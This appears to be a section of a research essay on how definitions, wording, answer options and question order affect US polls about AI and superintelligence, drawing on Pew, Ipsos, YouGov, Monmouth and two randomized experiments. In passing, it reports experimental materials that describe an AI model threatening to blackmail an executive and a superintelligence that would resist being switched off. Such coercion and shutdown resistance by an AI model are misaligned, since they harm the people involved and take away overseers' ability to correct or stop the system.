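| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Expert-level AI | As good as skilled human experts | 17% say never develop it; 49% expect it within 2 years |
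| | Superhuman AI | Better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | 30% say never develop it; 49% expect it within 5 years |

In 2025, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five, so the medians were close to two and five years, the same as the 2023 AIMS medians for AGI and superintelligence. This match doesn't show that definitions make little difference, because the polls were two years apart and the same number of years meant a later calendar date in 2025. Longer descriptions may have pushed the dates back, or people may tend to put advanced technology a few years away whenever a pollster asks.

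### The experiment that is missing

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned people to see "AI" or "superintelligence" in otherwise identical questions. The belief that "superintelligence" alarms people more than "AI" therefore rests on comparisons between polls, or between questions that described different technologies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is related, but varies the description of AI instead of its name. Participants answer questions, read a packet that does or doesn't describe AI in human terms, and answer again. Another group reads articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI, to check that one reading session can change views at all.

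Changing only the name in a question would mix the effect of the word with the effect of respondents picturing a different technology. A better design would vary the name and a description independently. Half the respondents would read "AI" and half "superintelligence", and some in each half would also read that the system surpasses people at nearly every mental task. If the names still produced different answers among people who had read the description, that would be a wording effect. If the answers differed only without the description, the name would matter mainly because it suggests a more powerful system.

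### When the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

Since September 2026, Americans have had a new reason to be unsure what "superintelligence" means. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers systems already in use. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

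The older meaning of "superintelligence" is still in use. In early December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies still said "AI", and that "superintelligence" typically meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The public may also be slow to switch. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reported a CNN analyst's finding that Google searches for "artificial intelligence" were ahead of those for the new term in all 50 states. Searches are only a rough guide to how people would read a survey question, since someone can recognize the government's term without searching for it.

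If a pollster now asks whether the government should ban superintelligence, one respondent may think of a machine that outwits humanity and another of the chatbot on their phone. The second would probably be less willing to ban it. If enough people read the question that way, support for a ban would fall even if no one had become less afraid of a machine that outwits humanity. The confusion could also make ordinary software seem somewhat more threatening, because of the word's older meaning. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) presents the new label as an attempt to improve the technology's image, but whether it does so is an empirical question.

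The name may also have become a political signal. Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy", and the CNN analyst cited polling that put approval of Trump's handling of AI at 30%. Mentioning President Johnson's name raised support for his policies in the Vietnam period. But a word closely tied to Trump could attract some respondents and repel others, which would widen the gap between the parties and leave the national average almost unchanged.

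A poll can limit the confusion by defining the technology in the question, as the Future of Life Institute's did. AIMS left respondents to decide what "superintelligence" meant, so its forecast would be much harder to compare with answers to the same question today.

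## Definitions and descriptions given before the question

If a pollster defines AI in the questionnaire, respondents don't have to guess what it means, but their answers may then depend on the definition. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's follow-up experiment, earlier questions stopped affecting answers once the question itself made the issue clear. A definition of AI could similarly reduce the effect of earlier questions. It could also lead most respondents to picture the same kind of system, and pollsters don't agree on which kind that should be.

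### Three definitions of AI

In January 2023, interviewers for the Monmouth University Poll (2023) told respondents that AI meant machines capable of "decision-making and thought processes similar to humans". They added that people sometimes describe this as computers "being able to think for themselves".

Pew Research Center (2025) used a less dramatic definition in a survey of 5,410 US adults. It described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. This definition includes a phone that turns dictation into text, which few people would say thinks for itself.

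Zhang and Dafoe gave a longer definition in their 2018 survey, reported in *General attitudes toward AI*. They described AI as computer systems that do things that "usually require human intelligence" and can do them "without explicit human instructions". Each respondent then read five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14. When asked about developing AI, 41% of respondents supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% didn't know.

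Monmouth, like Zhang and Dafoe, mentioned that AI can act without a person directing it. Monmouth's description of a computer that thinks for itself may sound as if AI has a will of its own, whereas Zhang and Dafoe followed this point with concrete examples. The full list, in *Appendix B* of their report, includes translating languages, blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and detecting plagiarism. A few items, such as identifying people from their photos, might bother some people, but none involves weapons or any harm that AI has done. Someone who read five of these examples had more reason to support AI than to oppose it.

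Because the examples were drawn at random, the 41% did not depend on a single set of five. The random draw also made it possible to test whether respondents who read about diagnosing diseases supported AI more than those who did not. About 714 of the 2,000 respondents saw each example, so the margin of error on that comparison would be about 4.5 percentage points. The comparison would measure the effect of one example, not of the whole definition, which everyone read.

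Pew also showed its definition to everyone, so we can't tell from its results what difference the definition made. A test would be easy to add, because the questionnaire Pew Research Center (2026) used in February 2026 already had a variable for randomly assigning people to one of two forms. In a survey as large as the 2025 one, showing the definition on only one form would measure its effect to within about 3 points.

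### 9% or 48% expecting more good than harm

Monmouth's interviewers defined AI, asked how much people had heard about it, and then asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". 9% of respondents thought this would do society more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected about equal amounts of each.

Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a question modelled on Monmouth's in the same poll that put support for a pause at 51%. This time 48% expected more good than harm, 31% more harm than good and 19% an even balance. With a margin of error of about 4 points, chance can't explain the 39-point difference between the polls in the share expecting more good than harm. But the polls also differed in ways other than the description of AI.

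| | Monmouth | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 26–30 January 2023 | April 2023 |
| Description of AI | Computers "being able to think for themselves" | Did not use this phrase |
| Answers | More good, more harm, or about equal | Several degrees of good and harm, with a neutral answer |
| Method | Live telephone interview | Online questionnaire |
| Respondents | 805 adults, mostly from random samples of phone numbers | 2,444 members of Prolific |
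| Adjustment | Weighted for region, age, education, gender and race | Modelled on age, sex, race, education, income, party and state |
| Other AI questions | Mostly jobs, quality of life and uses of AI | Mostly a pause, extinction and machines smarter than people |

Rethink Priorities said the cause was unclear but suggested, plausibly, that Monmouth's description could have made people imagine hostile or frightening machines. The words "really were able to" may have had a similar effect, because they imply that AI did not exist yet. Nearly half of Monmouth's respondents used voice recognition such as Siri at least once a week, so to make sense of the question they may have pictured something much more powerful than the AI on their phones.

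The answer options probably mattered too. Someone who thought AI would do slightly more good than harm could easily have chosen "about equal" in Monmouth's poll. The Rethink Priorities poll offered finer choices, and its share in the middle was 27 points lower. If finer choices had moved 27% of Monmouth's respondents from the middle to "more good", the share expecting more good would have risen from 9% to 36%, still 12 points below Rethink Priorities' figure. The share expecting more harm would have stayed 10 points higher than in the Rethink Priorities poll. Finer choices could therefore explain up to about two thirds of the gap in the share expecting more good, unless they also led some people to switch from harm to good.

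Monmouth's other questions also suggest that the answer options made a large difference. It asked the same people whether machines "with the ability to think for themselves" would help or hurt people's quality of life. Interviewers offered no middle answer, and 34% said help and 56% said hurt. The question included the supposedly frightening phrase, yet the share of favourable answers was almost four times as high as on the question about society. Some of the difference may be due to the change of subject to quality of life. When Monmouth asked about jobs and the economy, only 19% said help.

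A third poll makes the date and the telephone unlikely as main causes. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, by Marken and Nicola, reported an online Gallup survey of 5,458 adults from May 2023, a few weeks after the Rethink Priorities poll. The results were almost identical to Monmouth's, with 10% saying AI did more good than harm, 40% saying it did more harm than good, and half saying it did equal amounts of both. Gallup's later figures for "more good" were also low, at 13% in *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* and 9% in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Unless Gallup also described AI as thinking for itself, a poll can get a figure of about 10% without that phrase.

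Gallup and Monmouth both reported three answers, the middle one being equal amounts of harm and good. A 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, cited in *General attitudes toward AI*, asked about AI's impact on how people work and live in the next ten years. 77% expected a positive impact and 23% a negative one, which left nobody in the middle. Opinion may have changed between 2018 and 2023, but Monmouth's question got nearly the same answers in 2015 as in 2023.

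Gallup and Monmouth also started from random samples of the population, whereas Rethink Priorities relied on people who had signed up for paid studies. The sample or the method could well have had a large effect, because Monmouth and Rethink Priorities, both polling in early 2023, also got different results when they used nearly the same words. Both asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% against. Monmouth's interviewers had first described thinking computers. A frightening description should have increased support for regulation, but Monmouth found less. Something other than the description probably caused most of that 15-point gap, and it may also have contributed to the 39-point one.

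A split-sample experiment with four versions could separate the two leading explanations for the gap, the definition of AI and the answer format. Half the respondents would hear that AI means computers that can think for themselves, and half would hear Pew's definition. Within each group, half would choose from three answers and half would use a graded scale. With 500 people per version, 1,000 people would hear each definition. The margin of error for comparing the two definitions would be about 4 points, small enough to detect the definition's effect even if it accounted for only a fifth of the gap.

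Monmouth had a good reason to use the same wording in 2015 and 2023, because this let it measure change, even if the wording made the level of optimism misleading. The share expecting more good than harm went from 11% to 9%, well within the margin of error. But the share at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% to 55%. The definition can't explain that rise, because respondents heard it both times.

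### Longer descriptions of sixteen concerns

Two experiments have randomly varied what people read about AI. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes one that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 Americans. They rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems, on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The problems appeared one at a time in random order. For each problem, 200 participants read a short definition, and the other 203 read the same definition and then a longer description with examples.

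Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concluded that the extra information "made no difference" and that detailed descriptions are unlikely to distort surveys of concern much.

The experiment was too small to support the first of these claims. The median person's average concern was 2.63, and 75% of people averaged above 2, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 between people. The standard error of the difference is then

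SE = 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.09 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.32. The longer text may have had no effect, or it may have raised concern by almost a third of a step on the scale. If the true effect were 0.14, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 650 people per group.

The short definitions were also alarming. Participants in both groups read that autonomous weapons raised "the danger of large-scale, unchecked lethal force", and that a superintelligence might shape civilization in ways that harm humanity. Because both groups read these warnings, the experiment tested whether more detail added to their concern, but not whether the warnings themselves had raised it.

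Some of the longer descriptions gave reasons for less concern. The one on bias said that human biases may be harder to detect and fix than AI biases, and the one on suffering said that AI systems are not conscious as far as anyone knows. By contrast, the description of superintelligence argued that a machine told to make money would resist being switched off, and that losing control of it "could mean the end of all life on earth". An average across all 16 could hide a rise in concern about superintelligence if concern about other problems fell or stayed the same. People reading 16 descriptions in a row may also have started to skim.

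Travis M. offers other explanations. Participants may already have had stable views, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. They may also have been too concerned already for a few more details to matter, although the median concern was 2.63 out of 4, so most could still have reported more.

### Human-like language and articles about danger

The second experiment separated the style of a description from its content. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and three colleagues, analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles.

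Four of the five groups read a neutral explanation of either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each technology, one group read a version that described it in human-like terms and the other read a plain version. The human-like wording was that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version changed to nobody understanding "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth group read articles about the dangers of AI, which covered catastrophic risks, warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and tests in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

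Hou and colleagues measured thirteen outcomes, including who was responsible for harm, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and the three in the table below. They assessed the results with Bayes factors, which are ratios between the probability of the data if there is an effect and the probability if there is none. They treated a ratio above 3 in either direction as moderate evidence, a ratio above 10 as strong evidence, and anything from 1/3 to 3 as inconclusive.

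With both technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen outcomes gave moderate evidence that human-like language had no effect, with ratios in favour of no effect between 3.8 and 9.2. The thirteenth outcome, whether AI would be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive, with a ratio of 1.8. Human-like language changed the three outcomes closest to AI risk by about 0.03 points on five-point scales.

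| Outcome | Effect of human-like language | Bayes factor for no effect | Change after danger articles | Average change in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | +0.03 | 7.1 | −0.14 | −0.54 |
| Testing can make AI safer | −0.03 | 8.0 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| AI is good for society | +0.03 | 8.2 | −0.40 | +0.10 |

The evidence is weaker for language models alone. Only seven of the thirteen outcomes favoured no effect, and the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive, with a ratio of 1.9. Calculating a Bayes factor also requires an assumption about how large an effect would probably be if there were one. Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that figure, only two outcomes still gave moderate evidence of no effect. The experiment therefore makes a large effect of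 human-like language unlikely, but it doesn't make a small one unlikely.

The articles about danger had a clearer effect. Participants became less positive about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (a factor of 37). There was moderate evidence of no change in three other outcomes, and results for the remaining eight, including fear of losing control, were inconclusive.

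That last result is probably misleading. Hou and colleagues compared each participant's answers before and after reading, but for some outcomes they used different questions the second time. The later questions on control were more extreme, and one was about whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but much less among people who had read about danger. The danger articles raised fear of losing control by about 0.4 points relative to the other four groups, nearly as much as they changed the other two outcomes in the table. Comparing the groups is also fairer because participants were randomly assigned their articles.

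On the control questions, the technology people read about had more than ten times the effect of human-like language. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among those who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. One likely reason is that the articles on language models mentioned that nobody fully understands them, and participants were later asked whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands. If so, a relevant fact in a preamble can affect answers even when the writing is neutral.

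This complicates the distinction between describing AI and arguing about it. A description helps respondents understand the question, while an argument gives them a reason to answer one way, as the mention of technology leaders did in YouGov's pause question. The danger articles were clearly arguments. Pew's definition is a description, but the examples a pollster chooses can also give respondents a reason to answer one way, and so can a neutral statement that nobody understands how a system works.

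The danger articles had a larger effect than Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions, even though some of those descriptions also made an argument. The articles were seven or eight pages long, and their comparison groups read nothing alarming, whereas Clearer Thinking's comparison group had also just read a warning. The effects may also be closer in size than the headline results suggest, since Clearer Thinking's data are compatible with an effect of 0.3 points.

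Neither group of participants represents the American public. Travis M. used volunteers from an online recruitment platform. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 61% were under 40, only 7% were over 60, 43% were Democrats and 26% were Republicans. The researchers also excluded anyone who had studied computer science. Older people or people who know less about AI might respond differently to the same text.

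Hou and colleagues also dropped people who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly. This removed 38 of the 200 people who read the plain articles on language models, but only 9 of the 200 who read the human-like ones on recommendation systems. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. Even before reading, those left in the plain language-model group rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points lower than those left in the human-like language-model group. Measuring how much each person's rating changed reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

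The reading test also made participants more attentive than most poll respondents are. Pew's respondents read a single sentence about AI, and nobody checks whether they understood it. Neither experiment compared a one-sentence definition with no definition, which is the choice most pollsters face.

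## Excited, concerned or both: the Pew and Ipsos results

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) gave 5,023 US adults the same one-sentence definition of AI, then asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Half were more concerned, 38% chose "equally", and 10% were more excited.

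The same year, the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked people in 30 countries whether they agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Among Americans, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed, according to Second Raven's newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, which presents the Pew and Ipsos results as contradictory.

Both results could be accurate. Someone who likes a translation app may think AI products do more good than harm and still worry about how fast AI is spreading. But a person who saw only one headline would think either that Americans concerned about AI outnumbered enthusiastic ones five to one, or that Americans were evenly split.

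### Four differences between the questions

Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, whereas Ipsos asked them to judge AI products and services. Pew let people choose between excitement and concern, but Ipsos gave them a single favourable statement to agree or disagree with. The polls also treated undecided people differently, with Pew offering a middle answer but, online, no "don't know". Strictly, anyone who thought the benefits and drawbacks of AI products were equal should have disagreed with Ipsos's statement, so the 41% who disagreed did not necessarily think the drawbacks were greater.

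Whether a question asks for a feeling or a judgment seems to matter least. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens how positive or negative they felt about AI and whether its benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks. The share giving a positive answer was about the same on both questions, as was the share giving a negative one.

| Question, 2025 | Favourable | Unfavourable | Middle answer | Don't know |
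|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: excited or concerned about AI in daily life | 10% | 50% | 38% ("equally") | Not offered online |
| YouGov: positive or negative feeling about AI | 24% | 38% | 33% ("neither") | 3% |
| YouGov: benefits or drawbacks for society | 25% | 36% | 20% ("about equal") | 19% |
| Ipsos: AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% | 17% took neither side | |

The favourable share rises from 10% to 42% down the table, but only the one-point step between the YouGov questions comes from a single sample; the others compare different polls. A person can feel fairly positive about AI without being "excited" by it, which may help explain why Pew's figure is 14 points below YouGov's for positive feelings. Pew's respondents also judged AI pessimistically, with 57% rating its risks for society as high or very high and 25% rating its benefits that way.

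The mention of products probably explains some of the 17-point step between the last two rows. In YouGov's poll, 41% said AI had made a positive difference to the ease and convenience of daily life, and 24% said a negative one. For American society in general, 24% said positive and 44% said negative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast from a Pew survey in February 2026. In that survey, 30% of adults said using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said it hurt, while about half did not use chatbots. But 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. The format of Ipsos's statement could also explain some of the step, since some people agree with almost any statement.

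The answers to the two questions have also moved in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) treats agreement with the Ipsos statement as a measure of optimism. It puts US agreement at 35% in 2022 and reports a 4-point rise since then. By the 2025 poll, agreement had reached 42%. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025 the share more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%, and the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 50%.

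The Pew and Ipsos results moved in different directions, so the two polls probably weren't measuring one opinion on different scales. A better explanation is that many people found AI products more useful while growing more worried about AI's wider effects, though chance could account for some of the rise in Ipsos's figure.

### What a middle answer records

People may choose a middle answer because they have strong feelings on both sides, don't care much either way, or have no view. Taken literally, "equally concerned and excited" describes only people with mixed feelings. But in Pew's online questionnaire, people who were indifferent or had no view had to choose that answer, pick a side or skip the question, and only 1% gave no answer. When Pew offered "not sure" later in the same survey, 15% chose it for AI's benefits and 11% for its risks. Some of the 38% who answered "equally" were therefore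 probably unsure rather than torn.

YouGov's two questions from August 2025 suggest that the wording of a middle answer affects who chooses it. The share who took no side was 36% on the question about feelings and 39% on the one about benefits and drawbacks. Nearly all of those who took no side on feelings chose the middle answer, but about half of those who took no side on benefits and drawbacks said they didn't know. Someone who has never thought about AI can accurately answer "neither positive nor negative", but would have to compare the benefits and drawbacks to say they are about equal.

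The choice between "equally" and "neither" may also matter. In its February 2026 question about society, Pew offered "equally positive and negative", and 31% chose it. YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society a few weeks later and offered "neither positive nor negative", which 17% chose. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and destroy jobs can easily choose Pew's middle answer but not YouGov's. More of YouGov's respondents took a side. The share expecting positive effects was 31% in YouGov's poll and 16% in Pew's, a larger gap than for negative effects (46% and 40%). The polls used different panels and only Pew specified 20 years, so the middle answers may explain only part of the difference.

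An invented example shows how much a middle answer can matter. Suppose 100 people rate their excitement and their concern about AI from 0 to 10:

- 10 people rate their excitement 8 and their concern 3.
- 50 people rate their excitement 3 and their concern 8.
- 40 people rate their excitement 6 and their concern 5.

If the pollster offers Pew's three answers, the last 40 people will probably decide that 6 and 5 are close enough to equal. The result is 10 excited, 50 concerned and 40 in the middle, so concern leads by five to one. If the pollster removes the middle answer, those 40 people follow their slight preference for excitement, and the result is 50 to 50 even though nobody's feelings have changed.

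If the 40 had leaned slightly towards concern instead, the result without a middle answer would have been 10 to 90. Pew's real figures allow almost as wide a range. If everyone who answered "equally" had picked excitement, the result would have been 48% excited and 50% concerned. If they had all picked concern, it would have been 10% and 88%. An outcome between these extremes is more likely. Monmouth's question about quality of life, which had no middle answer, produced a split of 34% to 56%. Pew's result is good evidence that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but not that the other half would have chosen concern if there had been no middle answer.

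### Letting people choose several feelings

A pollster can also let people report several feelings without weighing one against another. In its 2026 poll of 1,099 adult citizens, YouGov listed ten words and asked people to select all that described how they felt about advances in AI.

| Feeling | Share selecting it | Feeling | Share selecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54% | Scared | 23% |
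| Concerned | 47% | Impressed | 21% |
| Skeptical | 38% | Excited | 16% |
| Curious | 31% | Overwhelmed | 14% |
| Hopeful | 23% | Indifferent | 11% |

The percentages add up to 278, and another 6% chose "none of the above" or "not sure". People who selected any feelings therefore selected about three on average. Respondents could choose both "cautious" and "curious", but YouGov's totals don't show how many did.

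YouGov's results are another reason to doubt that everyone in Pew's middle group was excited. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally excited and concerned. Taken literally, this means 46% felt at least as much excitement as concern, but only 16% of YouGov's respondents selected "excited". Some of Pew's middle group may have been curious or hopeful, words that Pew didn't offer.

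People reading a list may select only the words that fit them best, which weakens the comparison. In Pew's poll, 89% were either more concerned than excited or equally both, but only 47% of YouGov's respondents selected "concerned". Many of the others may have preferred "cautious". The list therefore reduced the count for both feelings, although it reduced excitement more. A select-all question is a good way to show that feelings coexist, but a poor measure of how strong they are or which one matters more.

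Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that, on average across 30 countries, 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53% said AI made them nervous. Since these add up to 105%, at least 5% of people on average must have felt both. The true overlap could be far larger. If Ipsos had made people choose between the two, the results would not have shown any overlap.

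### Pew's two forms

In its June 2025 survey, Pew randomly assigned people to one of two forms so that it could cover more topics without making the questionnaire longer (Pew Research Center, 2025). It asked half of them how big a role AI should play in forecasting the weather or developing medicines, and the other half about choosing jurors or identifying crime suspects. It also asked one half to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they liked, and the other half a song. Pew could have used the forms to test wording too, but it asked everyone the same question about excitement and concern.

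Pew Research Center also split its samples in other years. In August 2024 it asked one half about AI's impact on medical care and elections and the other half about its impact on the arts and the environment (Pew Research Center, 2024). In February 2026, according to that survey's questionnaire, it divided a list of chatbots between the two halves. None of these splits is a wording experiment, because the halves answered questions about different things.

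Pew randomly showed half the respondents "more excited than concerned" first and the other half "more concerned than excited" first, while "equally" always came last. This prevents the order of the first two answers from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't show how many people choose "equally" because it is offered or because it comes last. Leaving "equally" off one version of the survey would have shown how much it changes the share of people choosing each of the other two answers.

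Pew has changed the wording of its question once, between years rather than between forms of the same survey. The 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which became "artificial intelligence (AI)" in December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2023). The share more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%, and the share more excited from 18% to 15%. A real change in opinion over the 13 months between the surveys could have hidden an effect of the wording, but nothing suggests a large one. By August 2023, with the question unchanged, the share more concerned had risen from 38% to 52%, and the share choosing "equally" had fallen from 46% to 36%.

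### What people had in mind when they answered

On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults chosen to match the census, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools, or something abstract or futuristic. Pew's February 2026 survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to Gottfried and colleagues, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

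Second Raven found a larger divide in how people had weighed the benefits and drawbacks. About 64% had considered only how AI affected individuals, for example by saving them time. The other 36% had thought at least partly about society, including job losses, privacy and whether big companies would take most of the gains.

| What people considered | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
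| Only effects on individuals (64%) | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Effects on society as well or instead (36%) | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The difference between the groups is much too large to be chance. Agreement was 31 points higher among people who had considered only individuals, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Among the roughly 180 people who had thought about society, disagreement led by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That group could easily have been evenly divided, although Second Raven writes that the two groups reached opposing conclusions.

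Second Raven also concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. Its data can't establish this, because nobody assigned people to think about themselves or about society. People who already disliked AI may have paid more attention to its effects on society. The interviews also came after the question, so people's explanations could reflect their answers instead of causing them. Someone who had disagreed had to explain the drawbacks, and job losses are an obvious example, whereas someone who had agreed could mention a useful app.

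Even if thinking about society made people less favourable, it wouldn't fully explain the gap between Pew and Ipsos. Pew got the gloomier answers even though its question mentioned "daily life", which should have encouraged people to think about their own experience (though some may have taken it to mean everyone's daily life). In Second Raven's survey, 31% of people who had thought about society still agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, about three times the share in Pew's poll who were more excited than concerned.

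Second Raven describes its 30-point lead for AI (50% agreed and 20% disagreed) as familiar, but Ipsos had found an almost even split on the same statement (42% to 41%). The share who disagreed was half as large in Second Raven's poll, which chance can't explain. The difference could come from who took part or from the answer options, since 30% of Second Raven's respondents took neither side, compared with 17% of Ipsos's.

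### Worried for society, less worried for oneself

Pollsters can ask separately about people's own lives and about society, rather than infer from an interview which one respondents had in mind. In the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 Americans about both before they read any descriptions of AI's dangers. For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern and 36% chose one of the two lowest. For society, the figures were 55% and 21%.

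Most respondents (54%) were equally concerned for society and for themselves, while 43% were more concerned for society and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

Two larger polls from 2026 found the same tendency.

| Poll | Own life: favourable | Own life: unfavourable | Society: favourable | Society: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 23% | 31% | 16% | 40% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 31% | 28% | 31% | 46% |

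In YouGov's poll, the favourable share was the same whether people were asked about AI's effect on society or on their own lives. The entire difference came from people who expected AI to harm society but expected neither good nor harm in their own lives, or weren't sure how it would affect them.

In Pew's survey, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share was 16 points higher for people's own lives than for society. The gap was 18 points in YouGov's survey. It was 35 points in Clearer Thinking's, counting low concern as favourable and high concern as unfavourable. Second Raven's two groups differed by 60 points. The questions aren't the same, but these results suggest that a good part of Second Raven's gap reflects the kind of people who bring up society, and not only the effect of thinking about it.

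People can reasonably be more concerned for society than for themselves. A retired person has no job to lose but may have grandchildren looking for work. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among employed people, 41% expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but workers didn't expect to lose their own. Some of this difference may be optimism about oneself, because if AI does eliminate many jobs, many of the people who feel safe will be wrong.

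Question order might also have widened the gap. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked everyone about society first and about themselves immediately afterwards. Someone who has just predicted harm to society may answer the personal question by comparison and decide that their own life will probably go better.

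## Agree–disagree statements and one-sided questions

Ipsos gave people one favourable statement about AI products and asked whether they agreed. Many polls on AI policy use the same format, usually with a statement in favour of caution. One item in MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, for example, read, "I believe AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". AI Impacts lists 82% support for regulation in that poll. Some of the 82% may have agreed because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Others may have thought only of consumer protection, because the item didn't mention any drawbacks of regulation.

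### Why people agree

More than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005). The paper describes three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Some assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone they see as more expert or higher in status. Others are satisficing, in Krosnick's sense of settling for a good enough answer. People tend to look for reasons why a claim is true before reasons why it is false, so those who stop early will usually agree.

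Politeness and deference should matter less in online polls, where no interviewer is present, but online respondents can still be in a hurry.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly assigned people to yes–no questions worded in opposite directions. According to the summary of their results in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, acquiescence could raise the estimated share of people who believed some conspiracy theories by 50% or more. A 50% increase would make a belief held by 20% of people appear to be held by 30%. The wording mattered most among the very liberal, the very conservative, the young and the least educated.

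### Asking a statement and its opposite

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used a question about crime to measure people's tendency to agree with statements. They gave one random group of Americans the statement that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. A second group read the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% agreed. A third group had to choose between the two, and about 46% chose individuals.

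The groups were alike on average, so some people must have been willing to agree with either statement. Suppose that everyone would agree with at least one of them. Let *i* be the percentage who would agree only that individuals are more to blame, *s* the percentage who would agree only that social conditions are, and *a* the percentage who would agree with either:

*i* + *a* = 60

*s* + *a* = 57

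*i* + *s* + *a* = 100

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives *a* = 17, so *i* is 43 and *s* is 40. People whose answers depended on what the statement said were almost evenly divided, even though a comfortable majority agreed with each statement when it appeared alone. The 46% in the forced choice would make sense if most of the 17% picked social conditions when they had to choose, although chance could explain part of the difference. If some people would have rejected both statements, more than 17% would have accepted either one.

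These equations measure how many people would accept either statement, but not why. A person who blames individuals and social conditions about equally might agree with whichever statement they are shown, without being careless or deferential. Zaller and Feldman's account predicts this, because a statement about individuals brings to mind reasons for blaming individuals. A forced choice doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden opinion either, because people with no view might pick one of the alternatives at random, as Saris and colleagues point out.

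### The statement on extinction

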